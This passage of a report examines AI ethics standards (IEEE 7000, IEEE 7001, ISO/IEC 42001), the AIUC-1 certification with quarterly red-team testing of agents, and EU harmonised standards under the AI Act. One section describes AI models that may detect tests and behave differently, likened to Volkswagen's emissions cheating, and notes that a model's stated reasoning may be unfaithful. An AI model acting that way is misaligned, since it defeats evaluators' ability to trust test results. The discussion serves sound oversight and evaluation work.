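Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Yet its accuracy for people over 70 was far below the 60% they required overall. They explain that they couldn't find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, and that this problem would have to be solved before the model was used for anything else. That is defensible for an art installation, but someone who saw only the words "passed for fairness" would not know that the model performed so poorly for older people.

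The researchers count the rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement, but if 78.7% is the average over all answers, the model is now about ten points more confident than it is accurate. The different mix of images in the second test may also explain part of the gain in accuracy.

In this self-certification, the researchers assessed their own model before and after the changes, with support from an Austrian research programme. They covered only two of the six dimensions and, for lack of time, left out others with the same level of risk. Still, the study makes a good case for testing, because the tests revealed a serious weakness that the documents had not shown, and readers can use the published numbers to dispute the verdict.

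### Testing agents every three months

AI agents carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or changing customer records, so their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads the output. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a certification scheme for such agents. The scheme certifies specific agents based on both documents and tests.

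AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, includes the scheme's requirements as of July 2026. Six of them call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile inputs. They also look for harmful answers, answers outside its task, false statements, unauthorised use of tools, and any other risks the customer has defined.

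AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The agent's company limits which tools it can use, caps refund amounts and logs every action. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions or open restricted data. The report lists the pass criteria, the failures, the fixes and the retest results. This is much closer to a product test than anything Schabus describes in Vienna.

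Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC helps the company find and close gaps, then runs the tests. An auditor then judges whether the company conforms. Schellman was the first auditing firm in the scheme, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises the same service. AIUC issues the certificate, repeats its tests every quarter and requires a new audit every year.

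The vendor pays for certification and picks its auditor. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the certified agents. AIUC, rather than an outside body, also accredits the auditors. Its founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since failures would cost them money. That incentive works only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could hardly help clients close gaps and then certify the result.

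Zeltser notes that vendors also decide which agent to submit, and with which tools and data, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The requirement on catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, is to "implement or document guardrails", so documentation alone can be enough.

Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, reports in *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* that its agents went through more than 3,000 tests with "zero critical failures". If the tests were a random sample of the agents' ordinary work, this result would mean, with 95% confidence, a critical failure rate below about one in a thousand. Agents that handled 10,000 requests a day could then still fail critically up to ten times a day. But testers look for difficult cases instead of sampling at random, so the real rate may be much lower, except in situations they didn't think of. There may also have been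 less serious failures, which Harvey's phrase doesn't cover.

Harvey also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and says governance alone doesn't answer every security question. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates and ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### New versions, and models that notice a test

A vendor that updates its agent every week releases about thirteen versions between two quarterly tests, and the testers check only one of them. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent whenever something important changes, such as the underlying model, the instructions, the tools or the size of the payments it can make. The banks could limit the new tests to the parts the change affects. Many tests run automatically, so a vendor could probably repeat most of them for every release. But the vendor would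 then be testing itself for most of the year, and it may not know when its supplier has changed the underlying model.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen's cheating software detected the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. An AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and more tests of the same kind would then only reinforce the false impression.

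One remedy is to make tests resemble normal use as closely as possible. Another is to compare test results with records of what the agent does for real customers. AIUC recommends keeping records of inputs, outputs, tool use, permissions and human approvals. It advises against relying on the model's own account of its reasoning, which may not match how it reached the result. If an agent refuses every improper refund in the tests but pays some to real customers, anyone who reads the logs will be able to see the difference, but only after the money has been paid.

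This difficulty does not justify going back to certifying processes, because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor relies on the company's own tests, which a model could detect just as easily.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

A list of tests covers only what its writers thought of. Even the AIUC-1 requirement for customer-defined risks helps only if somebody has defined the right risks. Autischer and colleagues found the low confidence because they measured more than the original documentation did. An independent assessor who works inside an AI company, with broad access and plenty of time, is more likely to find problems that nobody listed.

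Such an assessor could read internal test results, question the engineers and try out models before release. Much of this material is confidential for good reasons and takes an expert to interpret, so a company could not achieve the same by publishing more documents.

A lot would depend on the terms. If the company decides what the assessor may see, it can keep her away from the weakest parts, much as a vendor can choose which agent to submit for AIUC-1. If it can also veto her reports, outsiders will read only the favourable ones. Letting the company remove trade secrets is easier to defend, but the missing passages may be the ones that support her conclusion. Readers would then have to trust her judgement, much as they would a certifier's.

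She would issue findings rather than a certificate, which would require her to decide whether something meets listed requirements. In a finding, she could express doubt or report a problem that no scheme's requirements cover.

Regulators already station examiners in large banks, and those regulators can order a bank to change. An independent assessor could publish a critical report but could not stop a release. There would also probably be too few assessors for all the businesses that build products on other companies' models.

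### Whether the system should exist

None of these tests assesses the purpose of the system. Autischer and colleagues note that since February 2025 the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. If an employer used the RIOT software on its call-centre staff, it would be about as accurate, but using it would be illegal. A more accurate version might be worse for the staff, because the employer would have more reason to use it.

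Defenders of testing can reply that legislators, not product certificates, are supposed to decide which uses to allow. Tests help them by showing whether a system can do what its seller promises. A ban on an emotion detector is much easier to justify when the detector is wrong about a third of the time. AIUC likewise leaves the decision to the organisation that deploys an agent rather than to assessors. Saparning's proposal goes a little further by tying permission to a particular use in a particular country, so the same model could be lawful in a gallery and forbidden in an office.

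But legislators have ruled on only a few uses, and for the rest, the company that hopes to make money from the system usually decides. IEEE 7000 at least requires a team to consider the question before it builds anything, even if management can ignore the answer.

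## What survives from the recommendations to the requirements

Readers can mostly judge how much of the original ethics reached the standards by comparing them with the guidance. The guidance is the 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has about 290 pages and covers subjects from classical ethics to law. Luccioni and Bengio (2019), in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, called IEEE's work the most extensive attempt up to then to set ethical guidelines for AI research.

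### The eight principles

The document rests on eight general principles:

1. Human rights: AI systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. Well-being: developers treat increased human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. Data agency: people can access their data, share it securely and keep control over their identity.
4. Effectiveness: developers and operators provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose.
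5. Transparency: people can always discover the basis of a particular decision.
6. Accountability: a system provides an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
7. Awareness of misuse: developers guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. Competence: developers specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation takes, and operators keep to it.

Fairness is missing from the list, although the introduction to the principles counts "social fairness" as part of ethics.

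Seven of the eight principles use "shall" in their original wording, which would make them requirements in a standard. Some would be impossible to meet. No developer can guard against "all potential misuses", and no auditor could confirm that one had. But IEEE offered the document as guidance for governments, businesses and the public to consider, so the principles are not binding. Transparency, the only principle that uses "should", came closest to being a testable requirement.

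The three standards are related to the guidance in different ways. IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes directly from it, as IEEE set up the working group in response to a recommendation in *Ethically Aligned Design* (IEEE, 2021). IEEE 7000 was developed alongside the guidance, but its working group started from Spiekermann's textbook. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from a different organisation, whose committee never promised to carry over IEEE's principles, so a principle missing from it was not necessarily lost in turning the guidance into a standard. That distinction will matter little to a buyer who wants to know what a certificate covers.

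### Four ideas in three standards

The table traces four of the principles and marks each one as required, recommended, informative only or absent.

| Idea in the guidance | IEEE 7000 | IEEE 7001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being as a primary measure of success | Informative only: the overview describes well-being as something the process can support | Absent | Recommended: consider effects on people's well-being |
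| People's control over their own data | Absent, though privacy is one of the values a team may find | Control is absent; a maker that claims a higher level for bystanders is required to tell them about data collection | Absent, beyond obeying the law |
| A discoverable basis for every decision | Required for the team's decisions about values, absent for the system's own decisions | Required in graded levels, which the maker chooses | Required only where the organisation finds controls on informing people necessary |
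| Respect for human rights | Required as a check of the value ranking against law and international guidelines | Absent | Recommended: consider human rights in the impact assessment |

The guidance on well-being lost the most in the requirements. It warns that a system can be legal, profitable and safe without doing anything for human well-being, and recommends judging every design by accepted measures of well-being. Luccioni and Bengio contrasted this with their field's usual practice of judging its work by isolated metrics such as accuracy.

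Suppose a new recommendation model for a video app makes people watch 10% longer and sleep half an hour less. Under the guidance, the model has probably failed. A team using IEEE 7000 might well find that sleep matters to users, but executives could still rank it below entertainment. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would assess the effect on individuals and could then accept it. Under IEEE 7001, the company would only have to explain the recommendations.

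IEEE (2021) does offer a separate document on assessing how AI affects well-being, but its title calls it a "Recommended Practice", IEEE's name for a document that sets out preferred rather than mandatory procedures. So even within IEEE's own series, well-being, the most ambitious of the eight principles, remained a recommendation.

The idea of data agency was more specific. *Ethically Aligned Design* calls digital consent a "misnomer", because most people click "accept" to get the service they want. It recommends that organisations and governments develop software agents that act for the individual and decide, case by case, who may process which data for what purpose. In the Vienna fashion shop, such an agent might let the shop track a customer until she leaves, so that an assistant can find her, but refuse to let the shop use the record for marketing.

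Spiekermann and Winkler's sample privacy requirement was that users can consent easily after reading something they understand. Meeting it would make a consent screen much better. But the guidance had already concluded that complying with existing models of consent isn't enough, so a team could follow IEEE 7000 carefully and end up improving a model that the guidance recommended replacing. The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 cover the data an organisation uses, such as its quality and origin, and don't give the people described in the data any control over it.

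A practical reason for this gap is that a personal agent works only with compatible systems, so one company can't provide data agency alone, even if it wants to. The guidance points to two IEEE projects that might have helped, P7006 on personal AI agents and P7012 on machine-readable privacy terms.

The human rights recommendations survived better than the table suggests. The guidance concedes that coding human rights directly into a system "may be difficult or impossible" and recommends including them in an ethical risk assessment. IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 contain something close to that. Spiekermann also recalls in Technology and Society that the IEEE 7000 working group sought to respect human rights frameworks. Several of the guidance's recommendations on rights are addressed to society as a whole, such as having regulators oversee the use of AI. A standard cannot impose duties on governments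 because it binds only the organisation that adopts it.

The remaining difference is between respecting a right and considering it. A right is supposed to protect a person even when violating it would benefit many others. A company does what ISO/IEC 42001 recommends if it considers the right and writes down the conflict, even if it decides against the person.

### How transparency became testable

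*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes "assurance transparency", which lets outsiders see the human decisions made over a system's life, from "machine transparency", which lets them see how the system works and why it produced an output. The value register in IEEE 7000 provides assurance transparency. It can show why two buttons are the same size, but not why the app sent an assistant to the wrong floor. IEEE 7001 covers both kinds of transparency.

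IEEE approved the project for IEEE 7001 in December 2016 and published the standard in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the July 2021 draft, which they helped to write. They define transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action or decision, in a form meaningful to the recipient.

That person's needs depend on who they are, so the draft has separate scales, each from 0 to 5, for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. These groups come almost unchanged from the guidance, which had also suggested a button that makes a care robot explain its last action and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Both suggestions reappear as levels on the scales. The table shows shortened versions of two scales, as they apply to robots.

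| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation in place of the manual | A log of sensor readings, commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
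| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if...?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Explanations that adapt continuously to the user | Tools for viewing the log |

Winfield and colleagues left level 5 for users undefined. The entry here comes from *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025). Each level for investigators includes the levels below it, but this need not be true for users, so a robot could answer their "why" questions without having a manual.

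Suppose a care robot refuses to hand a resident her evening tablet. At level 1, a manual explains how the robot handles medicines. At level 3, she can ask for the reason, and the robot replies that she already had her tablet at eight. At level 4, she can ask what it would do if she forgot tomorrow's tablet. If she falls ill that night, an investigator with a level 4 log can look up the refusal and the reason for it.

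The requirements are much more precise than the recommendations. A care home that wants a "transparent" robot can write level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators into the contract, then check on delivery whether the robot meets them. Winfield and colleagues call the draft a process standard because designers decide how to provide each feature, but many of the levels describe properties of the robot itself, which an assessor can test directly, for example by pressing a button and observing the result.

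The levels are also useful before anyone builds the robot. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company called nextVac that wants to sell robot vacuum cleaners to hospitals. It chooses level 3 for investigators and writes down that it doesn't need level 4 because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. A hospital that disagrees can dispute that specific reason.

The working group expected well-designed products to reach level 1 and deliberately set some of the higher levels beyond what engineers could do at the time. In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were ahead of the state of the art in robotics. A robot connected to a language model can now answer both kinds of question fluently, but its answers may not be true.

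### What falls outside the levels

A product can comply with the draft standard and still violate the principle behind it. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual would comply, and Winfield and colleagues expect practically every robot to have a manual. But the original principle was entirely about revealing the basis of a particular decision, which a manual doesn't do. The system has to give the reason for what it did only at level 3 for users or level 4 for investigators.

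Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its levels for all five groups, but sellers might do so anyway. The draft doesn't specify which levels are enough for a given product. Its drafters leave that to an ethical risk assessment, for which they recommend a British standard, BS 8611.

Another gap is that the requirements don't test whether explanations are true. The care robot may tell the resident that she had her tablet at eight when the real reason is that its camera failed to recognise the bottle. The draft's definition of transparency excludes false explanations. But the test for each level is whether the feature is demonstrably present, so the robot could still pass because it has a "why" function.

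Winikoff and colleagues propose asking how reliable the explanations are and what the maker has done to make them reliable. One check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes. If a tester deletes the eight o'clock entry from the robot's records and the robot still refuses, the explanation was wrong. A committee could write this check into a standard fairly easily.

Their scoresheet also covers several things that the levels leave out. The resident might ask how sure the robot is that she took the tablet, how often it gets such things wrong, or why it didn't do something, such as call a nurse. The scoresheet has no overall pass mark, though, so it is more useful for comparing explanations than for certifying a product.

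More explanation isn't always better. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people too confident in a model. They also worry that an explanation, because it is an interpretation, can introduce errors that a plain log would not contain. A detailed log can also conflict with privacy, especially in a home.

The example of a robot teddy bear shows a different limit. An ethical risk assessment of the fictional toy, RoboTED, found that a child might become addicted to it or come to believe that it cares for them. RoboTED does respectably in the transparency assessment, reaching level 2 for every group except the general public, where it reaches level 1 by announcing that it is a robot when it wakes. The manual warns parents about addiction and deception and explains how to reduce them. These warnings are honest and probably helpful, but the toy may still be addictive.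 Transparency was only one of eight principles, and a product can do well on it without meeting the other seven.

### Fairness and safety in the annexes

An AI management system needs objectives, and Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists candidates, including fairness, safety, privacy, robustness and accountability. The annex is informative, so none of these aims is binding. Fairness otherwise appears only in the advice in Annex B, which organisations may also decline to follow.

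Leaving fairness optional is defensible. A company whose AI sorts potatoes by size has little use for a fairness objective, and making one compulsory would produce a lot of needless paperwork. A duty to be fair, with nothing more specific, would also be impossible to verify. Every organisation still has to assess how its systems affect individuals and groups. Even if the company with the CV-ranking tool had never named fairness as an objective, it would have had to record that the tool deprived some women of the chance of a job.

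But a company that finds a problem with fairness has less to do if fairness isn't one of its objectives. It doesn't have to set a target, plan how to reach it, name someone responsible or explain the omission. A company has to explain in its statement of applicability why it left out any controls, but there is no such document for objectives. A potato sorter and a recruitment firm can both leave fairness out, and an outsider reading their certificates couldn't tell which of them had a good reason.

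The drafters could have required organisations to justify leaving out any aim on the list. An auditor could check for a written reason without deciding what fairness is, and the potato company would only need to write one sentence to comply.

IEEE 7000 explains that it doesn't discuss health, security and safety further because other standards already cover them at length. That is sensible, provided a company that follows IEEE 7000 also uses those standards.

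### Can a standard stop a system?

The guidance recommends that governments and industry identify decisions and operations that people should never delegate to AI. None of the three standards contains such a list. IEEE 7000 states that its processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical".

IEEE 7000 comes closest to providing a way to stop a project. The project team considers feasibility and possible harms before the design exists, and the standard lists "investment decisions" among the choices the analysis can inform. The analysis can lead to a decision not to build, but management makes that decision, as the telemedicine start-up in Vienna showed. The annex on legal, social and environmental feasibility is only informative, not mandatory.

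Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can withdraw a system whose risks exceed the company's criteria, but a manager can also accept the risks. A system with no transparency for any group fails to comply with IEEE 7001, but its transparency levels don't prevent anyone from selling the system, although a customer or a law might.

Individual engineers can also refuse to build something. Luccioni and Bengio place much of the responsibility on individuals and want researchers to ask themselves who will benefit or suffer from their work. IEEE 7000 expressly excludes guidance on engineers' personal ethical judgements and advice to whistleblowers, so an engineer who thinks management has ignored the value register will have to look elsewhere for help.

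### What Scheler's ethics has that the standard lacks

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) compares a draft of IEEE 7000 with the philosophy behind it, Max Scheler's material value ethics, rather than with IEEE's own guidance. Scheler thought that people perceive values through feeling, that some values rank higher than others, and that the lower ones are the easiest to feel. Pleasure ranks lowest, followed by usefulness, which engineers deal with most. Above these come whatever ennobles a person, then the good, the beautiful and the true, and finally the sacred, which here includes justice, peace and love for others and doesn't depend on any religion.

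The article breaks an ethical action into elements and looks for each in the draft. Four of them have a match:

| Element of action | Match in the draft |
|---|---|
| Someone senses that a situation is not as it ought to be and wants to change it | An organisation sets out to uncover and address ethical concerns |
| The person pictures what the action could achieve | The team identifies the values that the system could affect |
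| The person settles on one outcome | The team ranks the values and writes requirements |
| The person carries it out | Engineers design and build the system |

Other elements have no matching stage. They include the sensations and feelings people have while they act, and the experience of bringing about the change.

If Scheler is right that people notice values by feeling them, an engineer's unease halfway through a project is evidence about the system. That unease may appear only once she sees the system working, so a process that gathers values mainly at the start could miss it. The published standard refers to monitoring value concerns as well as uncovering and addressing them, which should catch some late discoveries. A team could also set aside an hour each month for people to say what bothers them, and record what it did in response. An auditor could check that the meetings took place,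 but not what people felt or whether they spoke honestly.

The standard also drops Scheler's ranking of values, though it keeps his vocabulary. For Scheler, justice is higher than usefulness whatever anyone thinks of it. Under IEEE 7000, project teams, stakeholders and leaders determine which values a system should serve. That suits organisations in different cultures, and it probably made agreement on the text possible.

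### Five kinds of change

The requirements omit some of the recommendations' content entirely, most clearly the decisions that people should never hand over to AI, but also the personal data agent. Both would have needed governments or whole industries to act, so a committee writing for single organisations had a reason to leave them out, but someone reading a certificate won't find any trace of them.

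Other ideas became optional, such as well-being in IEEE's series and fairness in ISO/IEC 42001. Much of value-based engineering was optional even before the standard came out. In 2020 its inventors, Spiekermann and Winkler, described the method in 14 methodological requirements and 20 recommendations. Optional advice still has some value, because a careful company will read it and a customer can write it into a contract, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a careless company.

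The recommendations on human rights largely became a duty to assess and document. This kind of change is the hardest to judge because its value depends on how people use the document. A record that nobody reads only adds cost, but one read by a journalist, a court or a new manager may show that a company knew about a harm and went ahead anyway, which can be expensive for the company.

IEEE 7001 narrows transparency to what someone can test. How much of the principle survives depends on the level the maker chooses, from very little at the low levels to much of it at the high ones. A buyer can therefore limit the loss by asking for a higher level.

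The standards also added procedures and records to the eight principles, which don't specify who checks a system, how often, or what happens after a failure. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits and corrections, which is how the CV company in the earlier example found its untested release. IEEE 7000 links each ethical requirement to a value and to the people who endorsed it. A company moves up IEEE 7001's scale for lawyers and expert witnesses by documenting its quality management, risk assessment and ethical governance. These additions may matter more than the losses for a company that would otherwise have only put the principles on its website.

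### How far to trust the comparison

The table covers only four ideas, and the standards would probably look better if it also included competence, effectiveness and awareness of misuse, which are closer to what management systems already do. ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff, and its impact assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse. That is narrower than "all potential misuses", but an organisation can actually do it.

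The coding also involves judgement. Someone could reasonably mark human rights in IEEE 7000 as "recommended", because a team has to compare its ranking with international guidelines but doesn't have to follow them. Even specialists get such distinctions wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes documenting impacts as a recommendation of ISO/IEC 42001, although the standard's clause on impact assessment uses "shall".

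The account of the levels in IEEE 7001 comes mostly from a draft, and IEEE's board approved the final text five months later. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published standard still has five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, but the details of individual levels may have changed.

*Ethically Aligned Design*, which sets out what IEEE's volunteers hoped companies would do, is free to download and copy. IEEE also offers the text of IEEE 7001 for free, but resellers charge for ISO/IEC 42001 and for the ISO/IEC/IEEE edition of IEEE 7000. A patient or job applicant may therefore have to pay to find out what a certified company has to do.

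## Who decides what counts as enough: European standards under the AI Act

A company that ignores IEEE 7000, IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC 42001 loses at most a certificate and perhaps some customers. European harmonised standards are also voluntary, but once the European Commission has accepted one, a high-risk AI system that meets it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong, while a company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance itself. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of September 2025 from the office that investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that following the standard "can be the only way" to show compliance in practice.

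This gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the standard, because the Act is vague on some of the most important points. It requires training data that are "sufficiently representative", an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and remaining risks that the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) judges "acceptable". ISO and IEC's drafting rules would not allow such words in a requirement. The company with the CV-ranking tool chose its own threshold, requiring the tool to shortlist women at no less than 80% of the men's rate. A harmonised standard could set that threshold for every recruitment tool in the EU, or leave each company to choose.

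### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The EU has worked this way since 1985, when it began limiting product laws to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical details to standards. The European Commission explained in a reply to the Ombudsman that, for AI, it starts the process with a request specifying which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, these are Articles 10 to 15 (data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy), 17 (quality management) and 43 (conformity assessment). The request went to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021.

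Experts write the drafts in JTC 21's working groups. Seven Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and point out problems, but they cannot vote or draft. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

The Commission reviews the resulting standard against a checklist. It should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. A company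 can therefore see which duties the presumption covers.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after publication. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

### When the maker can assess its own system

Many high-risk systems never need an outside assessor. Article 43 of the Act distinguishes three situations:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
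|---|---|
| Tools for recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and courts | The provider alone |
| Biometric identification at a distance, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law names, often a notified body |

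The CV company doesn't need a notified body, which is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. It does its own checks, signs a declaration and sells the tool, although an authority may investigate later. The wording of the standard therefore matters a great deal for systems like this, because nobody outside the company checks how it applied the standard before the tool reaches employers.

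For biometric systems, JTC 21's work also helps determine when an outside check stops being compulsory. A company that sells emotion recognition software must have a notified body assess it until there are harmonised standards for accuracy, data and the other technical requirements. Once those standards exist and the company follows them in full, it may assess the software itself.

### One harmonised standard so far

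The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A company that conforms to the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17, but not with the requirements on the system itself. Even if its procedures were in perfect order, the CV company would still have to demonstrate, without a harmonised standard, that its training data are representative enough.

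The other standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one that August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that the two organisations then announced they would aim for the last quarter of 2026 and let drafts go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. Skipping the second vote saves months, but it removes a chance to reject a text after the comments have changed it. By February 2026 the work had sped up considerably, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. As of October 2026, all the harmonised standards except EN 18286 were still in development.

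JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, though many of them have purposes other than the AI Act. One of the published standards sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, who might advise on fairness, but Europe does not yet have a harmonised standard for the data or accuracy of the systems they would advise on.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the 8 July amendment to the AI Act, cites the missing standards as one reason for postponing the Act's deadlines. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year late. Companies had reason to complain, since they would have had to meet vague requirements without the promised details. But people treated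 badly by a high-risk system in the meantime must wait for the Act's protection because a committee that has no duty to them missed its deadlines.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It instead points companies to a code of practice, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

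### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 was already available, and accepting it would have saved time. The Commission examined whether the standard could satisfy Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, sets out what standards for the Act should look like. The JRC objects that the international approach centres on risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

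Suppose the CV company's original tool, which shortlisted 20% of men and 15% of similarly qualified women, screens 50,000 women a year. The company estimates a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over this and paying €100,000, an expected loss of €2,000. Retraining the model would cost €30,000, so if the company considers only its own objectives, it will leave the tool unchanged. But 2,500 women a year lose a place on a shortlist, and under the Act's definition, the risk is that harm, not the company's legal costs.

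The contrast is less stark in practice, because the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 would have required the company to record the harm to the women. The company could then have weighed that harm against its own objectives and accepted it. The Act rules out that trade-off, but the provider must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a better definition of risk establishes whose losses count but not how many lost places are too many.

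### How EN 18286 differs

The clause titles and introduction of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), show how the committee changed its approach to try to close the gap. The final version has different clause numbers.

| Subject | Draft of EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Providers of AI systems | Organisations that provide, develop or use AI |
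| Starting point | Identify the legal requirements (4.2) and plan how to comply (4.4) | Identify what interested parties expect and decide which expectations to address (4.2) |
| Meaning of success | Compliance with the Act's requirements for providers | The organisation achieves its own AI objectives |
| Risk | One clause for risks to the management system (6.1) and another for risks in making the product (8.1) | One process, with criteria the organisation sets (6.1) |
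| Changes to a system | A separate clause (9.3) | Reassessment when the organisation proposes significant changes |
| After release | Separate clauses on monitoring (9.4) and on reporting serious incidents (9.5) | Controls that an organisation can leave out if it justifies this |
| Consulting people about their rights | Procedures in an informative annex (A) | Advice in Annex B |

The third row matters most. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can choose modest objectives, but a provider that uses EN 18286 can't aim below the legal minimum, because the draft says quality "can be understood as compliance" with the Act's requirements for providers.

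Separating the two kinds of risk is also an improvement. A shortage of trained auditors is a risk to the management system, while a tool that marks women down is a risk to other people, and a company shouldn't be able to offset one against the other in the same table. According to the draft's introduction, the standard will include explicit requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights.

The draft standard's procedures for consulting interested parties about fundamental rights are in an informative annex, so a company can conform without following them.

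EN 18286 is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, which calls for requirements on the product rather than on a company's competence or resources. The draft has clauses called "Resources" and "Competence". The exception arises because Article 17 requires a quality management system, and a standard for such a system has to cover the company. Still, the committee has so far delivered the text that most resembles existing management standards, and has yet to deliver those that would have to define how accurate or how representative is enough.

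### The objection about fundamental rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the main objection in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, even though these bodies are private and have little experience with fundamental rights, and Parliament has no binding veto over the texts they produce. A committee can test how much force a small part of a toy withstands before it comes off, but there is no comparable test for how much unequal treatment a job applicant should have to accept.

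The Ombudsman's letter supports part of this. It says that CEN and CENELEC have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection people's rights receive.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt see three ways for a committee to handle a word like "fairness". It can define the word itself, for instance by writing the 80% threshold into the standard, but it is unelected. It can record what people already agree on, but that won't be much, so companies would keep choosing their own thresholds under a text that looks official. Or it can require every company to run certain tests and publish the results, and leave the decision to people closer to the case. They favour this third approach, which they call "ethical disclosure by default".

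With this approach, an employer and its works council could see the CV tool's shortlisting rates for women and men before deciding whether to buy it. They would learn much more than they would from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the applicants still wouldn't have a say, and an employer in a hurry might buy the tool anyway. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices. Companies and buyers choose their own threshold if the standard doesn't contain one, but setting one is a political decision by the committee.

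As defenders of the system point out, the Act itself remains binding. An authority can act against a discriminatory tool even if its maker followed every clause of the standard, and existing laws against discrimination still apply, so no standards committee can legalise discrimination. These protections may not help an individual applicant much, because she is unlikely to know how the tool treated other people, and the authority has to overcome the presumption of conformity before it can act on her behalf.

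They can also point to the Commission's power to refuse a standard, which it used, in effect, when it ruled out ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's review is more than a formality. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

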